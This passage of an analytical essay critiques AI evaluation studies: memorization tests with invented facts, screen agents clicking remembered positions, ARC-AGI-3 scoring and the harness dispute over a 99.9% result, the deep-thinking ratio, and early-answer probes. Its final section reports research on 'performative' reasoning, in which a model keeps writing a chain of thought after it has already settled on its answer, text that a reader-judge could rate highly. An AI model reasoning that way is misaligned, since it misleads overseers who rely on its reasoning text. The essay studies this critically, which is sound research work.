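Llama's gap is less than half of Claude's, but Claude answers far more of the altered questions correctly. Ranking models by the gap alone would therefore favour the weaker one. A model that guessed at random on both sets would rank higher still, with a gap of zero.

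The error ratio compares mistakes instead:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on invented facts) / (1 − accuracy on real facts)

Invented facts raise Claude's error rate from 4.33% to 7.70%, a ratio of 1.78, and Llama's from 21.75% to 23.12%, a ratio of 1.06. But the ratio becomes unstable when a model makes few mistakes. A model whose accuracy fell from 99% to 98% would have a ratio of 2, worse than Claude's, after losing one point.

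Tighidet and colleagues do not combine these numbers into a single score, because a small gap between the two sets can mean either that a model is robust or that it does badly on both. But they rank their leaderboard by accuracy on the invented facts. This is sensible if one number has to come first, since neither guessing nor remembering the real facts would raise it much.

Llama also lost more accuracy on some questions than its small overall gap suggests. On reasoning questions whose answers change, it lost 6.6 points, not far from Claude's 7.8. These are only a quarter of all the questions, and its accuracy on the rest hardly changed overall, so the overall gap is much smaller.

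### Are the invented documents harder?

According to the published failure counts for these 300 reasoning questions and their 3,000 altered versions, Claude's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 89.2%, a net loss of 8.1% of its correct answers. Llama's fell from 77.0% to 70.4%, a loss of 8.5%. Five of the other seven models lost between 7.5% and 8.4%. Only the two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models lost more.

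It would be a little surprising if models of such different sizes, from different companies, had relied on memory to almost the same extent. The figures are about what we would expect if some 8% of the altered questions had wrong answers in the key or were unusually hard for all the models. They don't prove this, because the models were probably all trained on the same Wikipedia articles and might depend on them to a similar degree.

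Altered questions that keep the original answer don't settle the matter either. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions of this kind. Memory may matter less here, or the answer key may contain fewer errors because nobody had to compute new answers. The reviewers did find and correct 15 subtly flawed questions in one audit. Tighidet and colleagues could learn more by checking whether different models fail the same altered questions, or by asking people to answer both versions, but they report neither.

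Their more direct tests found little recall. If a model ignores the document and recalls the real fact, its wrong answer should match the answer to the original question. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, depending on the model. Another test changed only the numbers and dates and kept the real names, which might prompt a model to recall real facts. The rate was still between 1.95% and 3.22% in the four models tested.

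They also counted how often the names in each document appear in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data. Documents with more common names did not have larger gaps (correlation −0.103, confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028). Extra reasoning did not narrow the gap either. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the gap was 3.10 points at low reasoning effort and 4.36 at high effort, but the difference was not significant.

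MemoReason concludes that familiarity influences reasoning in more complex ways than simple recall. That may be right, but each of these results also makes it more plausible that the invented documents are slightly harder to read or contain some faulty questions. The accuracy on invented facts is easier to interpret than the gap. Claude answered 92.30% of those questions correctly, and it can't have memorized documents about places that don't exist. But the questions test fairly simple reasoning, such as subtracting two dates, and a quarter of them only require finding a fact in the text.

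### Agent-ScanKit: hiding what a screen agent needs

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-ScanKit*, apply the same idea to agents that operate phones and computers from pictures of the screen. They evaluated 18 open-source agents with 2 to 72 billion parameters on five benchmarks and ran the alteration tests in most detail on those with 7 or 8 billion. In most of these tests, they used only steps the agent had originally got right, then altered the screen or the instruction and measured the drop in accuracy:

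Δ = accuracy on the original step − accuracy on the altered step

Whether a small drop is a good sign depends on the alteration:

| Alteration | How Cheng and colleagues interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Cover the target with a 50-pixel black square | A small drop means memory |
| Erase the target and fill the space from nearby pixels | A small drop means memory |
| Show only the quarter of the screen with the target, enlarged | A small drop means reasoning |
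| Replace the first word of the instruction with empty brackets | A small drop means the agent can infer the word |
| Replace the instruction with "Click the Amazon APP" | A small drop means the agent ignores the text |
| Keep only the screen, or only the instruction | High accuracy means a shortcut |

Two further measures describe how the agent reacts to a changed screen. Visual memory consistency is the share of clicks that land within 50 pixels of the original click. The reflection score is the share of steps on which the agent goes back, returns to the home screen, waits or ends the task.

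When the target was covered, OS-Genesis-8B lost only 7.4 points, and 98.8% of its clicks landed in the same place as before. For Aguvis-7B, 99.5% of clicks did. AgentCPM-GUI-8B lost 49.8 points, and on 18.2% of steps it responded with an action such as going back or waiting. Cheng and colleagues conclude that many agents click where they remember a button being, without looking at the screen.

But a person asked to press the search button would probably press a black square if it was where search buttons usually are. The rest of the screen still shows where the button should be, so it is reasonable to infer its location. The agents also had no way to report that the button was missing. Erasing the target removes the black square but can leave a gap in a row of icons that shows where the button was. And since a click within 14% of the target, on the screen's scale, counts as correct, an agent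 that noticed the gap and chose the next button might still appear to have clicked from memory.

The enlarged screen is a better test because the target stays visible but moves. OS-Genesis-8B lost 96.2 points and put 95.6% of its clicks at the old coordinates, and OS-Genesis-7B behaved in much the same way. This is the paper's best evidence that agents remember positions, because blurring or odd scaling might make an agent miss but wouldn't explain why it clicks exactly where it clicked before.

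The other nine agents in this test returned to the old position less than 6% of the time, yet they lost between 36.5 and 62.0 points. Unnatural input explains these losses at least as well as poor reasoning does. The agents were used to whole screens, and an enlarged quarter of a screen may cut through a label or leave out the title that shows which page is open. Cheng and colleagues could have checked this by moving a button within an otherwise normal screen.

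### Instructions that make no sense

The text alterations are harder to interpret. When the first word was missing, most agents still chose the right type of action, but they more often typed the wrong text or opened the wrong app. GUI-Owl-7B lost 57.7 points. Typed text must match the expected text exactly, so an agent that copied the empty brackets into a search box would fail even if it understood the instruction.

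Cheng and colleagues treat a large drop under the false Amazon instruction as desirable, since it shows that the agent follows the text. GUI-Owl-7B lost 97.7 points and Aguvis-7B only 6.6. But if the agent can also see the user's overall goal, such as setting an alarm, ignoring the false instruction to open Amazon may be the more intelligent response. OS-Genesis-7B lost 85.4 points, which makes it look attentive to the text, although it mostly clicked remembered positions in the other tests.

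The last alteration has a similar problem. When given the instruction but not the screen, UI-TARS-1.5-7B correctly signalled that a task was complete 98.9% of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this an action shortcut. But if the instruction indicates that the task is finished, the agent doesn't need the screen, and a correct answer shows only that it can read the instruction.

Agent-ScanKit doesn't compare any of these measures with human judgements of the agents' behaviour, but its benchmark results allow a rough check against accuracy on desktop screens. When the target is covered, 99.5% of Aguvis-7B's clicks and 94.4% of OS-Genesis-7B's are unchanged, which makes the two agents look about equally dependent on memory. Yet on desktop screens, Aguvis gets 71.5% of steps right and OS-Genesis 12.4%. Enlarging the screen separates them better, with a drop of 47.0 points for Aguvis and 98.8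 for OS-Genesis.

Across the eleven agents, desktop accuracy has a Spearman correlation of −0.59 with the drop on enlarged screens and −0.25 with the share of clicks that stay unchanged under masking. This suggests that the enlarged screen is the more useful test, although eleven agents are a small sample and some may have had more desktop training than others. *Agent-ScanKit* claims that memorization often outweighs reasoning across these agents, but the evidence is convincing mainly for the OS-Genesis models.

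### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games scored against people

Researchers can avoid having to match two versions of a task by building tasks that nobody has seen and judging agents against people who are equally new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in *ARC-AGI-3*. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo or click a cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win, so it has to work this out by playing, then use what it has learned on harder levels.

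The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games different, they checked pairs of them for overlap. If one program could solve both games and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games were probably too alike. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for a competition. The designers deliberately gave the private games many mechanics that the public ones lack.

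Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For every level, the researchers ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and chose the upper-median player, who is third out of four or five. That player's count is the human baseline, h. If the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

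The real games have at least six levels, but *ARC-AGI-3* explains the weights with five. Suppose an agent plays such a game as follows:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3.000 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

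The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 6.125 / 15, or 40.8%. The agent completed levels with a combined weight of 10, so the most it could have scored is 10 / 15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used. By the formula, a level completed very efficiently can score up to 1.15² = 132%, although the paper's text gives the limit as 115%. The extra credit can make up for slower levels but not for unfinished ones.

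Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25% of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this as a penalty on exploration. The score doesn't distinguish moves an agent makes to learn the rules from moves it wastes through carelessness. The foundation stops an agent at five times the human action count, where completing the level would earn 4% of the credit.

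The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten players finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. As *VISTA* (2026) also notes, the baseline for a level includes only players who completed that level. A typical first-time player would therefore score below 100%, which makes the standard stricter than "average human" suggests.

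### From 0.5% to 99.9%

According to the April revision of the paper, the best score when the benchmark was released in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation's post *Claude Opus 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on what the foundation calls its Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a Provider Adapter harness.

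A harness is the software that controls a model's inputs, tools and memory between requests. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, so any reasoning it doesn't write down is lost. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can still use earlier work.

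ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting of Astra's reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affects Astra's score more than the effort setting does. Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. With effort set to "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the Provider Adapter's gain at that setting probably comes from keeping the conversation. Memory may also explain why "none" beats "low" on the Standard harness, because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which it can keep as notes.

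On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. The cheaper run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The benchmark defines intelligence as efficiency but counts only actions, so this difference in cost does not affect the score.

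### What OpenAI and ARC Prize conclude

OpenAI reported in its launch post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The post also quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra beat the human action baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That figure comes from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, where Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

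ARC Prize agrees that Astra passed the test it had set. Before launch, ARC Prize's researchers wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even on games that both could solve. They now find that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so scores at the top of the scale depend mostly on whether the model works out the rules. Even so, ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

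TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% figure spread alongside 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. TNW acknowledges that this is still an enormous improvement and that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

TNW goes further and argues that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The distinction is less sharp than that, since any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's interface. The Standard harness is also software around the model, and its restrictions affect the score. Both scores therefore depend on more than the model, just as they would if evaluators disagreed about whether to count runs that cheated.

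The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because every model plays under the same conditions. But a test of what an agent can do should cover the whole system, as the Provider Adapter score does. That score is also closer to the human comparison in one respect, since the people who set the baseline could remember their thoughts between moves. As far as ARC Prize describes it, the adapter gives Astra a better memory of its own play but no information about the games.

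This sets it apart from the harnesses that the foundation originally wanted to exclude. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had built their harnesses around a few public games, and the improvement didn't carry over to every new one. A harness can also contain a great deal of human help. For example, the foundation released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

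TNW mentions that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. If this is the Nvidia system listed in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, the comparison is unfair, because that system played the easier public games and the 30.2% comes from the semi-private ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 agent, explains that the foundation doesn't release the non-public games for general academic use. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the Astra tests on the same games.

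### Other explanations for failure and success

A low score on an unfamiliar game could reflect poor vision instead of poor reasoning. The foundation argues that vision isn't the problem, because Opus 4.6 read the screens well enough to score 97.1% with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write programs to process its observations, which could have made up for trouble reading the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims the opposite in its subtitle, that perception rather than planning governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If that's right, the 0.50% score at release understated how well models could reason about the games.

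A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of reasoning only if the games are unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize warned that a developer could train a model on many synthetic games resembling ARC-AGI-3, and it believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Its official leaderboard is meant for models without such training, but its post on Astra doesn't describe a check for it, and keeping the test games private wouldn't prevent it. New games in a different format would better test whether Astra's skill carries over.

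There is also little evidence that a high ARC-AGI-3 score predicts better work elsewhere. TNW reports that Astra scored 67 on a coding-agent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Claude Opus 5, which had scored less than half as much as Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The tie doesn't make the ARC result wrong, because coding may depend more on knowledge both models already have than on learning unfamiliar rules. But it suggests that a large lead on the games doesn't necessarily mean a lead on work with familiar tools.

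## The deep-thinking ratio: measuring effort inside the network

A high score on an unfamiliar game doesn't show how much effort a model put into finding its moves. The length of the reasoning text is an unreliable sign of effort, though developers often use it, because a model can write thousands of words while repeating itself. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effort inside the network with the deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose prediction comes close to its final form only in the last layers. Of the three meanings of genuine reasoning, the ratio comes closest to measuring an internal process, but late changes to a prediction don't establish that the answer depended on them. The tests used single exam questions, with no tools or agents.

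### Reading a prediction before it is finished

A language model computes each token by passing a hidden state, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 36 layers. Each layer adds a correction to the state. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

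The same matrix can convert the states between layers into predictions, a technique called the logit lens. After layer 10, it gives the prediction the model would make if the other 26 layers changed nothing. If the model has just written "6 + 7 =", the lens might assign the highest probabilities to a common word at layer 10, several numbers at layer 25 and "13" at layer 36. In an answer that Chen and colleagues examined, predictions for words such as "and" and "is" came close to their final form in early layers, while predictions for the results after plus and equals signs did so in late layers.

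The lens can decode middle layers incorrectly, because the matrix was built for the last layer's states. Some researchers train a separate correction for each layer to reduce this problem. Without that correction, a prediction may seem to form late only because the lens couldn't decode it in earlier layers.

Chen and colleagues compare the prediction at each layer, p_l, with the final prediction, p_L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

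D_l = H((p_L + p_l) / 2) − ½ H(p_L) − ½ H(p_l)

H is the entropy, which is higher when a prediction spreads its probability over more tokens. D is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the network. In a 36-layer network, 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, so tokens that settle at layer 31 or later count. An answer with 38 deep-thinking tokens out of 200 has a ratio of 19%.

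The threshold is lenient. If the last layer gives "13" a probability of 1, an earlier layer counts as close enough once it gives "13" a probability of about 0.3, even if it gives "12" the other 0.7.

The definition also uses a running minimum, the lowest divergence at any layer so far, which makes the rule ignore any later rise. The paper nevertheless describes this as a strict notion of settling. Suppose a token's divergence falls to 0.4 at layer 12, rises to 0.8 at layer 13 and stays there until layer 33. The running minimum remains 0.4, so the token settles at layer 12 and doesn't count as deep-thinking, although the network's prediction changed heavily near the top.

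Stricter rules seem to give very different results. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, treats a token as settled only from the layer where the lens's first choice stops changing. In six open models, between 33% and 85% of tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers, with GPT-OSS-20B the highest. The prompts concerned metallic glasses, machine learning and films, so late settling is common in ordinary text as well as difficult mathematics. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, keep the values 0.5 and 0.85 but require the divergence to stay low. They say the measure flags too many tokens to be informative by itself. By comparison, the two sample answers that Chen and colleagues print have ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%.

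### Results on eight model variants

The main tests used three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The eight variants come from four models. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other two variants were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Each variant answered every question 25 times.

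For each variant and benchmark, Chen and colleagues ranked the answers by their ratio, divided them into five equal bins and correlated the bins' ratios with their accuracy. They repeated this for measures based on length and on the model's confidence, which Pathak and colleagues used as a filter:

| Measure | A high value means | Average correlation | Negative results out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
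| Deep-thinking ratio | Many tokens settle late | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | Predictions are far from an even spread over the vocabulary | 0.605 | 3 |
| Shorter length | The answer has few tokens | 0.594 | 3 |
| Negative entropy | Predictions concentrate on few tokens | 0.571 | 4 |
| Log-probability | The model gave its own tokens high probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | The same, on an exponential scale | 0.219 | 10 |

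The ratio has the best average, but it beats shorter length and self-certainty in only 20 of the 32 comparisons each. Its lead over shorter length comes from a single variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which did better with longer answers on three of the four benchmarks and so greatly lowers the average for shorter length. Without that variant, shorter length averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.68.

Chen and colleagues object that preferring short answers is an adjustment made after seeing the results. The objection is reasonable, because nobody can be sure in advance whether longer answers will be more or less accurate. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 93.3% for moderately short answers to 44.4% for the longest tenth, but for Qwen3, an unusually long answer was not a sign of failure.

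But the ratio's correlation with accuracy can also change sign. For Qwen3-30B, it was 0.855 on AIME 2025 and −0.657 on AIME 2024, the same competition a year earlier. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, it was −0.192, 0.161 and 0.247 on the three mathematics sets.

The correlation with accuracy also depends on the settings. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare predictions, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025 changed from 0.869 to −0.698. The paper attributes this to the divergence's numerical instability. Comparing raw hidden states instead gave 0.633 on AIME 2025 but only 0.172 on HMMT. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 weakened the correlation, while accuracy rose with the ratio at all depth fractions tested from 0.80 to 0.95.

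Chen and colleagues checked these thresholds and fractions with only one variant, on one of the four benchmarks they used to validate the ratio. They also say that a lower depth fraction is stricter and reduces the ratio, which contradicts their definition. A lower fraction lets more layers count as deep, so it can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged.

### Five bins in place of hundreds of answers

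AIME has 30 problems a year, so each variant produced 750 answers per set. The published correlation for each set uses five points, each an average over 150 answers. Averaging removes most of the variation between answers, which can make a weak relationship look very strong.

Suppose the accuracy of the five bins is 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58%, and their average ratios rise in equal steps. The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. To find the correlation over single answers, number the bins 1 to 5 and give each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The covariance is 0.04, and the standard deviations are 1.414 for the bins and 0.498 for correctness:

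r = 0.04 / (1.414 × 0.498) ≈ 0.06

The AUROC would be about 0.53, barely better than chance. Bins with accuracies of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% would also give a binned correlation of 1, but the correlation over individual answers would be 0.57. The binned correlation depends on how regularly accuracy rises with the ratio, and hardly at all on how much it rises. Chen and colleagues don't report the correlation over individual answers.

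Binning is a good way to see the shape of a noisy relationship, and the competing measures in the table all went through the same procedure. But with only five points, even the comparison between measures is fragile. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so log-probability and negative perplexity rank the answers identically and should produce the same bins with the same accuracies. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on AIME 2025, log-probability has a correlation of 0.616 and negative perplexity has one of −0.677. Only the spacing of the bins along the horizontal axis can account for this difference. Because a change of scale can reverse the result, an average lead of 0.08 over self-certainty is weak evidence that the deep-thinking ratio is the better measure.

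### Length, difficulty and the mix of tokens

The bins also mix answers to different questions. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time, always with a ratio of 20%, and a hard one right 10% of the time, always with a ratio of 14%. The ratio would predict correctness well across the two questions, even though it would be the same for right and wrong answers to either one. The correlation would then come from the model finding some questions harder than others, without any link between deep thinking and success on a given question.

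Chen and colleagues collected 25 answers to each question, so they could check this by subtracting each question's average ratio and seeing whether the right answers still score higher. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for length, comparing each answer with the correct answers to the same question. Length hardly mattered for easy questions or the hardest questions. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer.

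Han-yu Wang's (2026) *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* also finds different patterns when comparing questions and when comparing attempts. Problems that took people longer also drew longer traces from reasoning models. But among attempts at the same visual puzzle, people took longer when they succeeded, while models produced longer traces when they failed. On a test of relational reasoning, the models' traces were longer when they succeeded, when Wang analysed the models separately. Each model made only one scored attempt per item, so comparing attempts at the same item means comparing different models. It doesn't show what happens when one model tries the same problem repeatedly.

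Length can distort measurements of hidden states too. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how directly a model's hidden state moves from the start of its reasoning to the end. Longer paths tend to be less direct because they have more steps, and harder problems produce longer paths, so harder problems seemed to go with less direct movement. Once the researchers adjusted for length, harder problems went with more direct movement in programming, mathematics and logic.

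The deep-thinking ratio, which they didn't study, depends on length in a different way. Chen and colleagues note that a longer answer has a larger denominator. But it also has more tokens that could count as deep, so the ratio falls only if the extra tokens tend to settle early. This may happen when a model repeats itself. In the answer that Chen and colleagues examined, the token "13" appeared in earlier and earlier layers after its first use. If failed attempts contain more repetition, as Han-yu Wang found on the relational test, the ratio may partly measure repetition.

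The deep-thinking ratio measures the share of an answer's tokens that settle late, so an answer with a lower ratio can still contain more of these tokens in total. In the paper's two sample answers to a geometry problem, the wrong answer has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens. The right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710. If each deep-thinking token is a unit of effort, the model put more than five times as much effort into the wrong answer.

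The two answers also differ in style. Much of the wrong one consists of second thoughts in ordinary prose ("Wait", "maybe"), while the right one has many equations. Since common words tend to settle early and results of calculations late, a change in style could alter the ratio even if the reasoning stayed the same. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) warns of this problem in comparisons between bodies of text. In the comparisons it classed as high or medium risk, leaving out whitespace tokens reversed every positive effect. The same remedy would work here, by comparing numbers with numbers and connecting words with connecting words.

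In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) apply two of these checks to a rival score. The score measures how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to the layers that change it most. They report AUROC over single answers instead of correlations over bins. They also show, for one model on one mathematics benchmark, that the score still predicts correctness among answers of similar length, but a simple token count remained a competitive predictor.

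### Choosing among 48 answers

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose between answers to the same question, where differences in difficulty can't explain the result. The model starts 48 answers, and the method calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each. It drops the lower half, finishes the rest and takes a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

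| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Half with highest self-certainty | Half with highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
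| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Voting over the half of the 48 answers with the highest ratios never did worse than voting over all of them, and it used about half as many tokens. It also beat selection by self-certainty in seven of the eight comparisons. These results are better evidence for the ratio than the correlations are, because they show that the ratio has some ability to pick out good answers to a given question.

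The improvements are small, however. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the largest gain over the full vote is one problem. The paper also gives two figures for the full vote by GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another. The saving comes from dropping half the answers, and dropping them at random would save as much. A vote over 24 random answers would show what the ratio adds, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

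The first 50 tokens also seem too few to measure the effort that went into solving a problem. GPT-OSS-120B's answers on AIME 2025 averaged 6,400 tokens. In the correct geometry solution, the first 50 or so cover little more than a plan to use coordinates and a restatement of the two circles. Yet selecting by these tokens gave 94.7%, compared with 94.0% when the method used the whole answer and 92.0% when it used the first 100 tokens. Perhaps some openings lead to better solutions. The ratio would then be useful for saving computation, but it would measure how the model starts rather than how much effort it makes.

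### Whether late settling is effort

On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B answered more questions correctly at higher reasoning settings but had lower ratios, with the same weights. A measure of effort should rise when a user asks the model to try harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model shifts its work from depth to length, so each token needs less revision. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that neither the ratio nor the token count measures effort on its own. They also warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings.

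Another reason for doubt is that a token may settle late because the last layers are fine-tuning its probability. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes that models spend about half their layers adjusting the output probabilities rather than combining new information. It also found, using interventions, that harder problems don't shift the computation to deeper layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar depth of processing on everyday language questions, school arithmetic and competition mathematics, and no significant difference in depth between models trained to write long chains of thought and the models they were built from.

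Some of the evidence is positive. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) varied the number of links in a chain of relations and found that models used more layers to combine information as the chain grew. The clearest evidence came from models trained on the task with few constraints. The number of layers used may depend on difficulty in some models and tasks, but it would have to do so fairly consistently to be a general measure of effort.

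Nobody has yet shown that the ratio works for agents. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied related measures in multi-turn runs involving research, coding and tables. Later turns relied more on the middle and deep layers than the first turn did. They attribute this to the task's growing complexity, but the text the model had to read also grew with every turn, so length could again be the explanation. The reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-30B came close to their final predictions at almost the same depth, 92% to 94% of the way through the network on one measure. Cui and Luo don't relate any of these measures to whether the agent completed its task.

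File paths, commands and copied error messages in an agent's text may settle at different depths from ordinary prose, so an agent that ran more commands could get a different ratio without reasoning differently. Computing the ratio also requires access to the network's internal states, which outside researchers can't get for most commercial models.

Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the reasoning in answers with high and low ratios, so they tested the ratio only against accuracy. It might identify answers that are likely to be right without measuring the quality of their steps. Having raters compare the reasoning in correct answers to the same question would test this and control for difficulty.

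Testing whether late settling improves answers would require an experiment. To test the effect of length, Han-yu Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem, then measuring how often each budget leads to a correct answer. Depth is harder to change without damaging the model. One option would be to train two copies of the model on the same problems and solutions, with one also trained to reach its predictions in earlier layers. If both copies solved new problems equally well, that would suggest late settling isn't necessary for correct answers.

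## Early-answer tests: whether the model decided before it finished reasoning

The deep-thinking ratio measures how late in the network each token settles, but not when in the trace the model arrives at its answer. Researchers use two methods to find that point. In forced answering, they stop the chain of thought partway and make the model answer immediately. In probing, they let the model write without interruption and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict its eventual answer from the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If either method recovers the final answer after a tenth of the trace, the rest of the trace may have contributed nothing to that answer.

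Both methods give evidence about whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but neither quite shows that the model has already decided. A forced answer shows what the model would say if interrupted, which may be a good guess made before it has decided. A probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may not be using that information.

### Reasoning Theater

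*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. It calls reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Such text can still be sound. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which offers preliminary evidence from one open model, describes reasoning that is often locally correct but has no effect on an answer the model had already settled on. A judge that reads only the text could rate this reasoning highly.

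The models answered four-option exam questions without tools. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a 57-subject exam in which many questions mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science set. For comparison, Gemini-2.5-Flash read the same part of each trace and predicted which option the model would choose. It was instructed not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option.

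On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. To quantify the contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy rose over the trace:

performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of text reader's accuracy|

| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
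|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They interpret a rate near zero as genuine reasoning, because each new step then raises the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy by about the same amount. But the rate doesn't measure the gap between them. If the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 100% and the text reader's from 20% to 60%, the rate is 0, even though the probe is 40 points ahead throughout.

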